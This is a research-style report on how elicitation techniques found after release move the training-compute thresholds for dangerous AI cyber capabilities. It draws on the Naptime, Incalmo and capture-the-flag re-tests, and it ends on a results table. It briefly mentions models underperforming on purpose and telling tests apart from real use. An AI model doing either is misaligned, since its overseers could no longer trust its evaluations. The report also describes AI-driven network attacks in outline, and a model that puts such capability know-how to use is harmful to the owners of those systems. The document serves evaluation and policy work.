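# How capability gains found after release change the training compute at which AI models become dangerous

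## What a capability threshold in training compute is, and how later testing moves it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Regulators use it to pick out models for closer oversight, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and developers can estimate the figure before training starts. Some of the capabilities that come with more compute are hazardous, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. A regulator worried about one of these capabilities would want to know how much training compute is needed to produce it.

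Test results are provisional because people keep finding better ways to use released models. A model that failed a test for a hazardous capability at release may pass it a year later, even though its weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its behaviour) have not changed. The capability then turns out to need less training compute than anyone had assumed.

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations in the whole training run, whereas chip makers quote speeds in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in a week at full speed. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train,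 or about 110,000 of those chip-weeks, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took $3.4 \times 10^{25}$. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, roughly 24 times GPT-4's total. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, a rate at which a 24-fold increase takes about two years.

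These figures are outsiders' estimates, and some are rough. The Claude estimate is based on a remark about cost, and the true figure could be between $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.0 \times 10^{26}$. The Grok 4 estimate is based on public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can hide a smaller shift in the threshold.

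Sources also disagree somewhat about which training compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, because in 2024 fine-tuning typically added about 1% to it. A recital of the EU AI Act counts fine-tuning as well. The difference may matter more now because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training.

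### From a test result to a compute limit

The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP pose "systemic risk", and US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required reporting above $10^{26}$ FLOP. Both thresholds were set to trigger duties such as notification, while some proposals would forbid training above a stated amount of compute.

To tie a compute limit to a particular danger, a regulator needs a capability threshold, which is a stated level of performance on a hazardous task, such as solving half of a test set. Testers run models of different sizes on the set. The smallest training compute at which a model passes is the threshold compute. The regulator sets the limit below it, on the reasoning that models under the limit lack the capability. This assumes that capability rises with training compute and that the smaller models failed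 because they could not do the tasks.

An invented example shows how later testing can move a capability threshold. Three models take a test with a pass mark of 50%, first at release and again a year later, when testers have better agent software.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score at release | Score on re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 \times 10^{25}$ | 10% | 15% |
| B | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | 35% | 55% |
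| C | $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ | 60% | 80% |

At release, only C passes. The threshold compute is $2.5 \times 10^{26}$, and a regulator who wants some margin sets the limit at $1 \times 10^{26}$. In the re-test, B passes too. The threshold falls by a factor of five to $5 \times 10^{25}$, which is about one year of growth in frontier training compute. The limit now permits models with twice the compute of one that has the dangerous capability. A more cautious regulator who had set the limit just above B's compute, because B had failed, would have made the same mistake on a smaller scale. A still fails, but so did B a year earlier, so the threshold could fall again.

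Threshold compute also falls because developers learn to train more efficiently, so newer models reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler treat this as a reason to consider lowering compute thresholds over time. Efficiency gains affect models that developers have yet to train, whereas a re-test changes the assessment of a model that people already use and whose weights may be free to download.

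### Why a failed test settles little

When a model solves a hazardous task, testers know it can do at least that much, but they learn much less from a failure. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but cannot, even in principle, establish upper bounds, because testers have no way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. Their main example is Google's Project Naptime, where new software around an unchanged model raised its score on a vulnerability test many times over.

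Misleading failures often have mundane causes. The software that passes the task to the model can cut off part of the instructions. The model can refuse, or submit an unchecked answer with most of its allowance unused. It can also run out of its allowance, which McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might underperform on purpose, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that tests across the field are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

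A pass can mislead too, if the solutions were in the training data or the model found a loophole in the scoring. Test tasks only stand in for real ones, so the lower bound applies to what the test measures and not necessarily to what the model can do in practice.

Tests give a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and researchers differ on how far above it the true level might be. Barnett and Thiergart allow that, for misuse by humans, testers need only be better than the attackers at drawing out capabilities. But they think current evaluations fall short even of that, and that testers lose this advantage once attackers have the weights. Re-testing adds a further difficulty, because the relevant attackers include those in later years, who will have newer tools. Heim and Koessler are less worried. They expected in 2024 that enhancements after training would be unlikely to raise a model to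 the level of one with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. If they are right, a regulator can still learn something about the range of a model's capabilities when it fails a test, but not enough to set a limit right next to that model's training compute.

Much of the published research helps little in judging this. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim made without reporting how testers elicited the capability is a claim about the testing configuration rather than the model. In their audit of academic papers, only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether the reasoning mode was on.

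### What "elicitation" covers

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, having copies of the model criticise one another, and using scaffolds. A scaffold, also called a harness or agent, is the software around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage its memory.

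People use the word loosely, for three interventions that bear differently on a compute limit:

- **Better prompts, tools and scaffolds.** The weights stay the same, and a customer with ordinary access can often do the work.
- **More computation at run time.** The weights again stay the same, but the model gets more attempts or a larger token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and write on one task.
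- **Further training.** Fine-tuning changes the weights. It needs access to them, or to a service that trains them on the customer's behalf, and it uses training compute of its own.

A post-release elicitation gain, in the strict sense, is a rise in a released model's measured capability that comes from prompts, tools, scaffolds or run-time computation. Fine-tuning produces an altered model, so its results are best used as a comparison. Unlike fine-tuning, strict gains leave the model's training FLOP count unchanged, so a limit on training compute does not capture them. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime bases its obligations on training compute, and none bases any on run-time computation.

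Scaffolds and run-time computation are hard to separate in practice. A scaffold that lets a model try, check and try again also makes it use more tokens, so an experiment that changes both at once can't show which one improved performance. Fine-tuning is easier to separate, but summary figures often don't do so. AISI says that elicitation can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, a factor known as compute-equivalent gain. Heim and Koessler give the same range for "post-training enhancements", but that term includes fine-tuning, so applying the range to prompts and tools alone may overstate their effect.

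### Counting attempts: pass@k

More attempts can carry a model over a threshold with no improvement in the model or its tools. Testers report results of this kind as pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves when it gets k attempts at each and one success is enough. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out the simplest version. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

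$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a model has a 4% chance of solving each task in a test set on any given attempt. It scores 4% at pass@1, 34% at pass@10 and 56% at pass@20. If the threshold is solving half the test set, the model reaches it with twenty attempts per task but not with one.

Scores with different k are therefore not comparable, and no formula converts one into the other, because the result depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. A second model could also score 4% at pass@1 by having an 8% chance of solving each task in half of the set and no chance on the rest. Its pass@20 would be 41%, and its score would never exceed 50%, however many attempts it made.

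Testers do not know $p$ and have to estimate it from samples. The standard method, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, is to draw $n$ samples for a task, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples, picked at random from the $n$, contain no correct answer. With one correct answer in 20 samples, pass@10 is 50%. The simpler formula, applied to the observed 5% success rate, gives 40%, and it underestimates pass@k on average. Two testers using the same $k$ can therefore report different scores if they use different formulas.

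The pass@k estimator assumes independent samples, so it doesn't apply to runs where the model learns from its earlier tries. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra submissions added about 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and about 9 when it was not. A score from such a run is comparable to other scores obtained with the same feedback, but not to a pass@k score.

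### Three results of a re-test

Suppose that testers keep all this constant and run the old and new models again with better elicitation. An earlier model may now pass, as B did. If it took less training compute than any model that had passed before, the threshold compute drops to its level. Earlier models do not always take less compute than later ones. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that GPT-4.5 took more training compute than its successor, GPT-5.

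Another possibility is that only the newest models gain. Had C risen from 60% to 80% while A and B stood still, C would be more dangerous than it had seemed, but it would remain the smallest model to pass and the threshold compute would not move. McFadyen and colleagues saw something like this on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the two oldest of six models levelled off early and the later ones generally kept improving as their token budgets grew. (If no model had passed before, a gain of this kind establishes a threshold compute for the first time.)

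Later testing can also find almost no gain. On HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and the average score rose by 0.3 points. A null result like this leaves the threshold compute unchanged and gives some reason to trust it, though the team warns that a different scaffold might still have produced a larger gain.

The threshold compute falls only when a smaller model passes, and the size of a model's gain doesn't reliably show whether that has happened. B's score could have risen from 35% to 49% without changing the threshold, but two more points would have cut it by a factor of five.

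## Google's Naptime: the same models re-tested on finding vulnerabilities

In June 2024 Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, re-tested two OpenAI models that had scored badly on a Meta benchmark two months earlier. The team changed the test conditions but not the models' weights. One of them, GPT-4 Turbo, went from almost no successes to solving every task in one category. The case is directly relevant to compute limits because the team gave an older, weaker model the same re-test, and its results give some idea of how early a model could have had this capability.

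OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. Meta published its benchmark on 18 April 2024 and Project Zero published the re-test on 20 June, according to *HonestCyberEval* (2024), a later paper on automated hacking tests. Developers had therefore been using GPT-4 Turbo for about seven months before the higher scores appeared. Project Zero had been building its software, Project Naptime, since mid-2023, before GPT-4 Turbo came out, so the delay had little to do with waiting for new techniques.

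### One answer and no reasoning

One part of Meta's benchmark *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could exploit vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make a program misbehave. The model had to supply an input that triggered the flaw in a program about 100 lines long. The researchers generated these programs mostly at random so that models could not have memorised the solutions.

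Project Zero later re-ran two categories of tests, buffer overflow and memory corruption. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. On the buffer overflow tests, a model earned half marks for changing a certain value in memory and full marks for changing it to the required value. The memory corruption tests covered a wider range of flaws, and a model scored either 1 or 0 on each test.

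The model received the whole source file and had to reply with a single answer in a fixed format, without any reasoning. It could not run the program or see the effect of its answer. Bhatt and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo because the original GPT-4 did not support this format.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on buffer overflows and 0.16 on memory corruption, and most of the other models scored zero on buffer overflows. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models had "a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in their present state. They expected progress to come from better models, since models with better general coding ability scored higher. They did not discuss how much more the existing models might do under other conditions.

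### What Project Zero changed

Glazunov and Brand (2024), who ran the re-test, thought the format was unrealistically hard. Human researchers form a hypothesis about a flaw, test it and revise it, but a model that has to answer at once cannot do this. Naptime let models write out their reasoning and gave them a code browser, a Python interpreter for calculations and constructing inputs, and a debugger for watching the program run. When a model reported success, Naptime ran the program to check.

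Each run could last up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would explore several hypotheses within one run, but found this very inefficient, so they started up to 20 independent runs per task and reported pass@k. That score has some practical meaning because answers can be checked automatically, so a user can discard nineteen failures without reviewing them by hand. Without such a check, the user would have to guess which of the twenty answers was right.

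The team also ran Meta's original prompt 1, 10 and 20 times per task, so its results include a baseline with the same number of attempts. It added two newer Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and left out models without proven skill at using tools. It tried to include models from the French company Mistral but could not, because the multi-step set-up did not work reliably with Mistral's interface.

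Naptime and the baseline both get twenty attempts per task, but Naptime can use much more computation. Its attempts allow up to 16 steps each, or 320 in total, while each baseline attempt is one short answer. Glazunov and Brand also didn't publish a run with, for example, reasoning but no tools, so the results don't separate the debugger's contribution from the effect of the added reasoning.

### What "up to 20x" compares

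Glazunov and Brand announced that Naptime had raised performance on the benchmark "by up to 20x". That figure refers to GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows, which rose from 0.05 to 1.00. The trade press repeated the 20x figure, for example in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI*.

| Buffer overflow tests | Meta's paper | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
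|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The headline 20-fold gain compares Meta's published score of 0.05, which should correspond to Project Zero's single-attempt runs, with a Naptime score of 1.00 that GPT-4 Turbo needed more than one attempt per task to reach. When the model had one attempt per task in both setups, its score rose from 0.02 to 0.71, a factor of about 35. With 20 attempts in both, it rose from 0.20 to 1.00, a factor of five.

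Ratios are unreliable here because the starting scores are close to zero. A score of 0.02 could have been anything from 0.015 to 0.025 before rounding, which alone could put the factor of 35 anywhere between about 28 and 48. The differences, 69 percentage points at one attempt and 80 at twenty, are more stable. The gain is very large by either measure, and extra attempts explain little of it, since one Naptime run did far better than twenty answers to the original prompt.

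The averages understate the change in one respect. Glazunov and Brand report that every success with the original prompt earned only half marks, which a model could get by producing an input of roughly the right length. The GPT models hit the right length more often than the Gemini models because their answers varied more. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.20 therefore came from half marks on about 40% of the tasks. If a regulator had defined the capability threshold as solving half of the tasks completely, every model would have scored zero by that measure in the original test.

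Anyone who used the original results to work out which models were near the threshold would also have wrongly ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 20 attempts at the original prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.02. With Naptime, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.99.

### A new crash detector and an unintended solution

The published rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on the memory corruption tests compares two different models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 in Google's re-test, but only 0.16 in the results Meta posted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The 0.24 matches Mistral Small's score. Glazunov and Brand accurately presented both numbers as top scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo's own gain from elicitation was from 0.16 to 0.76.

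Part of the remaining rise comes from the scoring. Crashes did not always reproduce consistently, so the team added AddressSanitizer, a standard tool that detects memory errors as a program runs. The team also found that some of the generated programs contained a check that halted them on unexpected characters, which let a model cause a crash without finding the flaw Meta had intended it to find. The team removed the check and reran all the tests. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the original tests and the second is for the corrected ones.

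| Memory corruption tests | Original prompt, 1 attempt | With new detector, 1 attempt | With new detector, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 / 0.09 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.32 / 0.26 | 0.42 / 0.32 | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
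| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.60 / 0.58 |

On the original tests, adding the detector doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32 with the same prompt and one attempt, even though the model did nothing differently. Allowing 20 attempts raised the score to 0.42, and Naptime raised it to 0.76. When the changes are counted in that order, the detector accounts for 0.16 of the 0.60 gain, repeated attempts for 0.10 and Naptime for 0.34.

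On the corrected tests, Naptime raised the memory corruption score at 20 attempts from 0.32 to 0.55. This increase, a factor of 1.7, is the figure to use for Naptime's effect on memory corruption.

Naptime hardly helped on these tests when models had a single attempt. On the corrected version, GPT-4 Turbo gained six points, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost three and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost five. Most of the benefit appeared only over many runs. Repeated Naptime runs kept finding new solutions, whereas repeating the original prompt stopped improving results by about the tenth answer.

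Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose further when Google's team extended the main experiment. On the original tests, it went from 0.60 to 0.68 when the team doubled the number of runs to 40, and to 0.76 when the team instead doubled the length of each run to 32 steps. The team reports no such extensions for the OpenAI models and did not search extensively for the best settings. The published scores, like Meta's, are therefore lower bounds on what the models can do.

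### How far back the capability went

Suppose the capability threshold is a score of 0.5 with 20 attempts. On the buffer overflow tests, no model reached it with the original prompt. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.21. The capability was therefore already present in GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, but the re-test did not find it in GPT-3.5 Turbo, released that March. The developers did not disclose the training compute of any of the four models, so a later section uses outside estimates to convert the interval between these two releases into training operations.

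Glazunov and Brand attribute the gap between the two OpenAI models to smaller models' difficulty in using Naptime reliably. A model has to request the right source code, write valid Python, run the program and report the result, and a mistake at any of these steps can spoil the run. If smaller models generally have this difficulty with scaffolds, then scaffolds widen the gap between strong and weak models, and a limit set just below the weakest model that has passed would be safer than the size of GPT-4 Turbo's gain suggests.

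Adding one sentence to the prompt complicates this. Meta's prompt for the buffer overflow tests never mentioned that the program had a vulnerability, and the Naptime team had kept that omission. In the transcripts, it appeared to be holding the smaller models back considerably, so the researchers added a sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to reach the top score. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had scored 0.26 with 20 attempts, then scored up to 0.72. The added sentence is fair because a real attacker knows what he is looking for and would tell the model, and it does not reveal where the flaw is, though one could argue that working out what kind of problem it faces is part of the task.

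Flash now passes without better tools. It came out after GPT-4 Turbo, so its pass does not give an earlier date for the first model to reach the threshold. But Google built Flash as a lighter model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the training compute needed to pass may well be lower. Glazunov and Brand expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve in a similar way, but they published no run that tested this. GPT-3.5 Turbo would have needed to gain 29 points to pass, and Flash had gained 46.

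The memory corruption tests give some independent evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo really was weaker. The team did not report a misleading prompt there, yet Naptime raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by only seven points at 20 attempts on the corrected tests, compared with 23 to 27 points for the other three models. Its final score of 0.39 was below the threshold, but it had passed the uncorrected tests with 0.56. If nobody had noticed the easy solution, the re-test would have dated the capability eight months too early.

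These results make it likely that GPT-3.5 Turbo was below the threshold in June 2024, though by less than its score of 0.21 suggests. That score may also understate how much the model improved. All of its successes with the original prompt had earned half marks, and the team does not say whether its successes with Naptime did. If those were complete solutions, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from fully solving none of the tasks to solving about a fifth of them. The tables also give no error margins, so Flash's 0.47 and GPT-4 Turbo's 0.55 on the corrected tests may not reflect real performance on opposite sides of 0.5. Finally, GPT-3.5 Turbo is a single model. Meta had published memory corruption scores for ten models, including several with downloadable weights, and Project Zero re-tested two of them.

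### Small programs and real ones

Glazunov and Brand cautioned that the tests left out much of actual security work. Every test program contained a flaw that the model could reach through the program's input, whereas in real software much of the effort goes into finding the right place to look and understanding what an attacker could control. They thought models needed substantial progress before they would make a meaningful difference to a security researcher's daily work. Their practical verdict in June 2024 was similar to Meta's in April, even though the scores were so different.

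Later systems have made some of that caution out of date. Google Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* reports that BigSleep, Naptime's successor, found 45 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in six months, compared with 37 for a conventional automated tool. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as able to combine flaws into complete attacks, and gives this as a main reason for its restricted release. However, these are newer models, so their results are little evidence of what GPT-4 Turbo could have done on real software.

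Meta continued to test models on single answers for a while. A month after the re-test, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 405B on the same kind of small programs and found it 22% or 23% better than GPT-4 Turbo (the paper gives both figures). The paper acknowledged that Naptime had shown how tools and scaffolding could improve such results, but left this for future work. Its conclusion that the model offered no dramatic uplift in exploiting software therefore came from a method that had missed most of GPT-4 Turbo's ability on buffer overflows. Meta released the model's weights for download at the same time, so anyone could build the missing scaffold.

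A 2023 model has scored 1.00 on one category of the old tests, so they have little left to measure. Inspect Evals maintains a version, *CyberSecEval_2*, which was updated in February 2026 but includes no scores for recent models. Researchers have moved to real programs, where scores are much lower. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym* reports that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, reproduced 11.6% of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in a May 2026 run. GPT-4.1 was no longer a leading model by then, but it is newer than GPT-4 Turbo, and the gap between its score and the perfect score on Meta's small programs supports Project Zero's caveat.

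Test conditions can still hide most of a model's ability, sometimes by design. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests the harder task of turning real vulnerabilities into working attacks. When the researchers switched OpenAI's default safety filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the model used any tools, and the remaining attempts made no progress towards an attack. An outside team with ordinary access would have measured an ability of about zero. The filters protect the public while the model stays on OpenAI's servers, but a low score obtained through them is no evidence of what the weights can do without them.

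The closest recent counterpart to the Naptime experiment is *SWE-Test* (2026), which tests whether models can find an input that reaches a given point in real C and C++ programs, with or without feedback from running the programs. In seven set-ups tested both ways, all using Anthropic's Claude Code as the scaffold, feedback raised the average pass rate from 19.3% to 36.4%. The best of all the set-ups with feedback reached 55.0%.

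## Re-tests with attack toolkits and better agents

Naptime gave its models a debugger, but the models had to do the hacking. Incalmo, a toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, carries out most of the hacking and needs a model only to choose the next task. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) classes both as complex scaffolds, but they have different implications for a compute limit. If the toolkit supplies most of the skill, even a small model may pass a test with it, so the threshold compute could be very low.

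### Attacks on networks of 22 to 50 machines

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that must pass through several machines to reach anything valuable. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each. Ten follow published designs or real breaches, such as the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax, and a program generated the layouts of the other 30. A system succeeds on a network if it reaches at least one critical asset (a key machine or data file) in any of five attempts of up to 75 minutes each.

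In most earlier systems, the model writes commands for a command line and reads the output. With Incalmo, the model picks from five kinds of task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional software carries it out using a library of known exploits. Two further services record the findings so far and work out possible routes to a target. The model can query these services instead of searching through pages of old output.

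With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. The best alternative with the same model succeeded on three. It gave the model an ordinary command line and a prompt that the team had written with a security expert, and it had done better than three published systems on a first set of ten networks. Successful Incalmo attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

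Extra attempts explain little of the difference. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, so at least 149 of its 200 attempts worked. The command-line system did not succeed in all five attempts on any network, so at most 12 of its 200 attempts worked. The criterion for success is lenient, though. Incalmo reached at least half of the critical assets on 21 networks and all of them on nine. The command-line system got no more than 24% of the assets on any network.

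### How much of the skill is the model's

To find out what mattered, Singer and colleagues changed the model and removed parts of the toolkit, mostly on the first ten networks.

| Set-up | Models tested | Networks with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete toolkit | Ten, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Model cannot query the two services | Several | 1 to 5 fewer than with the complete toolkit |
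| 19 small ready-made actions instead of the five tasks | Ten | 0 of 10 |
| Model carries out all the tasks itself | Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |
| Model carries out only the moves between machines | Sonnet 3.5 | 3 of 3 |

Changing the model made much less difference than changing the toolkit. With Incalmo, Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's small models, succeeded on most of the ten networks, whereas larger models using a command line succeeded on two. Haiku was less efficient. In one attempt it wasted 35 minutes infecting the same 15 web servers twice, but it still reached the data.

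In the ten failures with ready-made actions, the models had working exploits among those actions and could still query the services, but none of them could combine the small steps into a complete attack. The five tasks also required reliable execution over many steps.

Anthropic takes the results to suggest that Sonnet 3.5 could reason strategically well enough when the toolkit handled the details, but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems on its own. Singer and colleagues' logs of three other models suggest that weak planning is also a problem. When these models worked at the command line, between 47% and 90% of their commands were unrelated to the goal. The toolkit also helps with planning, because its menu of five sensible tasks removes most opportunities to issue irrelevant commands.

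But a toolkit needs some kind of planner. Caldera, an established attack program with more than 1,000 scripted actions and no language model, made almost no progress on the same ten networks and often attacked the machine it was running on. On the three networks where Incalmo failed with Sonnet 4, the model did not account for the fact that a scan from inside a network can find things that a scan from outside misses. Running Incalmo with a simple scripted planner would show how much the model contributes, but Singer and colleagues report no such test.

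An attacker can use a model and the toolkit together, and the Incalmo code is public, so for a compute limit it may not matter which of them supplies the skill. The threshold compute for attacking such networks would then be that of the smallest model that works with Incalmo. The experiments do not show how small that is, because all ten models in the comparison succeeded on more than half of the networks and their developers have not disclosed the training compute. The team also tried models with downloadable weights and got no meaningful results, so there is some minimum, but it may depend more on how well a model follows instructions than on its size.

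The Incalmo toolkit works only on flaws that someone has put in its library, which weakens this reasoning. Those flaws are known vulnerabilities, which a network's owner can patch. Anthropic said in June 2025 that some of the tools were built for the test scenarios and that attackers would need new ones to threaten real networks. The test networks also had no active defences. Incalmo must have succeeded on at least 27 of the 30 networks with generated layouts, so it works on unfamiliar layouts, but not necessarily on unfamiliar flaws. A model that has the skill itself can apply it to software that no toolkit developer has considered.

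It therefore makes sense to record two compute thresholds, one for models with general-purpose tools such as a command line or debugger, and one for models with specialised attack toolkits. The second will be lower, and it should affect where a compute limit is set to the extent that the toolkit works on targets its developers did not have in mind. Incalmo was later tested in this way on a live network.

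### When models stopped needing the toolkit

The first version of the Incalmo study, from January 2025, covered ten networks and six models. With the toolkit, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without it, they succeeded only once, when Sonnet 3.5 took a single file from one network.

A year later, Anthropic published a sequel, *AI Models on Realistic Cyber Ranges*. According to a passage quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 could now succeed on "a minority of the networks" without the Incalmo toolkit, using only a command line and standard open-source security tools. Anthropic compares three attacks on the simulated Equifax network. Sonnet 3.5 without the toolkit gave up before it found the target. With the toolkit, the same model took the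 contents of all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 without the toolkit recognised a well-known flaw from 2017, wrote its own exploit and got data from at least two databases.

Anthropic released Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so by this comparison the Incalmo toolkit brought the capability forward by 15 months. The gap would be 11 months if the researchers used the upgraded Sonnet 3.5 of October 2024, which has the same name. A regulator who tested models only with standard tools would have dated the capability to Sonnet 4.5, even though Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo could do more on the same network.

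The 15-month figure depends heavily on the threshold. If stealing one file is enough, the interval shrinks to 11 months, because Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, had already done that on the Equifax network with the expert's prompt and no toolkit. If the threshold is taking all 48 databases or succeeding on most of the networks, the interval is longer than 15 months, because Sonnet 4.5 did neither without the toolkit. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the Equifax network in only two of five attempts, and it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in the sequel.

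These results also come from a company testing its own product. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on cyber defence exercises, notes that the test networks were not publicly available when its team did its evaluation, which made it hard for outsiders to check the results. But later evidence from other testers points the same way. AISI has observed the newer Claude Mythos Preview carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests.

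Newer models still benefit from some of what Incalmo provides. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested four models on 1,148 multi-machine attack scenarios without giving them ready-made exploits. All four did substantially better when the researchers told them which services the targets ran and which known flaws those services had. A toolkit that reliably supplies this information can therefore still give models a capability earlier, even if they no longer need help with the exploit itself.

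### Capture-the-flag exercises

Most cyber re-tests use smaller problems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the participant has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, by breaking a cipher, analysing a program or exploiting a flaw. Scoring is automatic, so researchers can compare many agents with little effort. InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 such tasks at high-school level, has been used in more re-tests than most other task sets.

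Published scores on InterCode-CTF, a hacking benchmark, rose from 40% in 2023 to 72% in September 2024 and 95% in December 2024. GPT-4 set the first score. The 72% came from EnIGMA, a scaffold that lets models use interactive tools such as debuggers. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) reported the 95%. The paper came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The models, the number of attempts and the number of tasks all changed between results, so the 55-point rise does not measure the effect of better elicitation alone.

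The Palisade team left out 15 tasks, mostly because they relied on web pages that no longer existed. In the team's run with a basic agent, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks, as many as in 2023, but that is 47% of the remaining 85 tasks rather than 40% of the original 100. The team got the 95% result with five attempts per task and a second model, o1-preview, which wrote plans for GPT-4o to follow. The team's other runs can be used to separate these effects.

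| Model | Agent | Attempts per task | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Basic | 1 | 40 (47%) |
| GPT-4 | Basic | 10 | 53 (62%) |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 1 | 26 (31%) |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 10 | 43 (51%) |
| GPT-4o | Improved | 5 | 79 (93%) |
| GPT-4o, with plans by o1-preview | Improved | 5 | 81 (95%) |
| GPT-4o mini, with plans by o1-preview | Improved | 5 | 71 (84%) |
| o1-preview | Basic | 1 | 49 (58%) |

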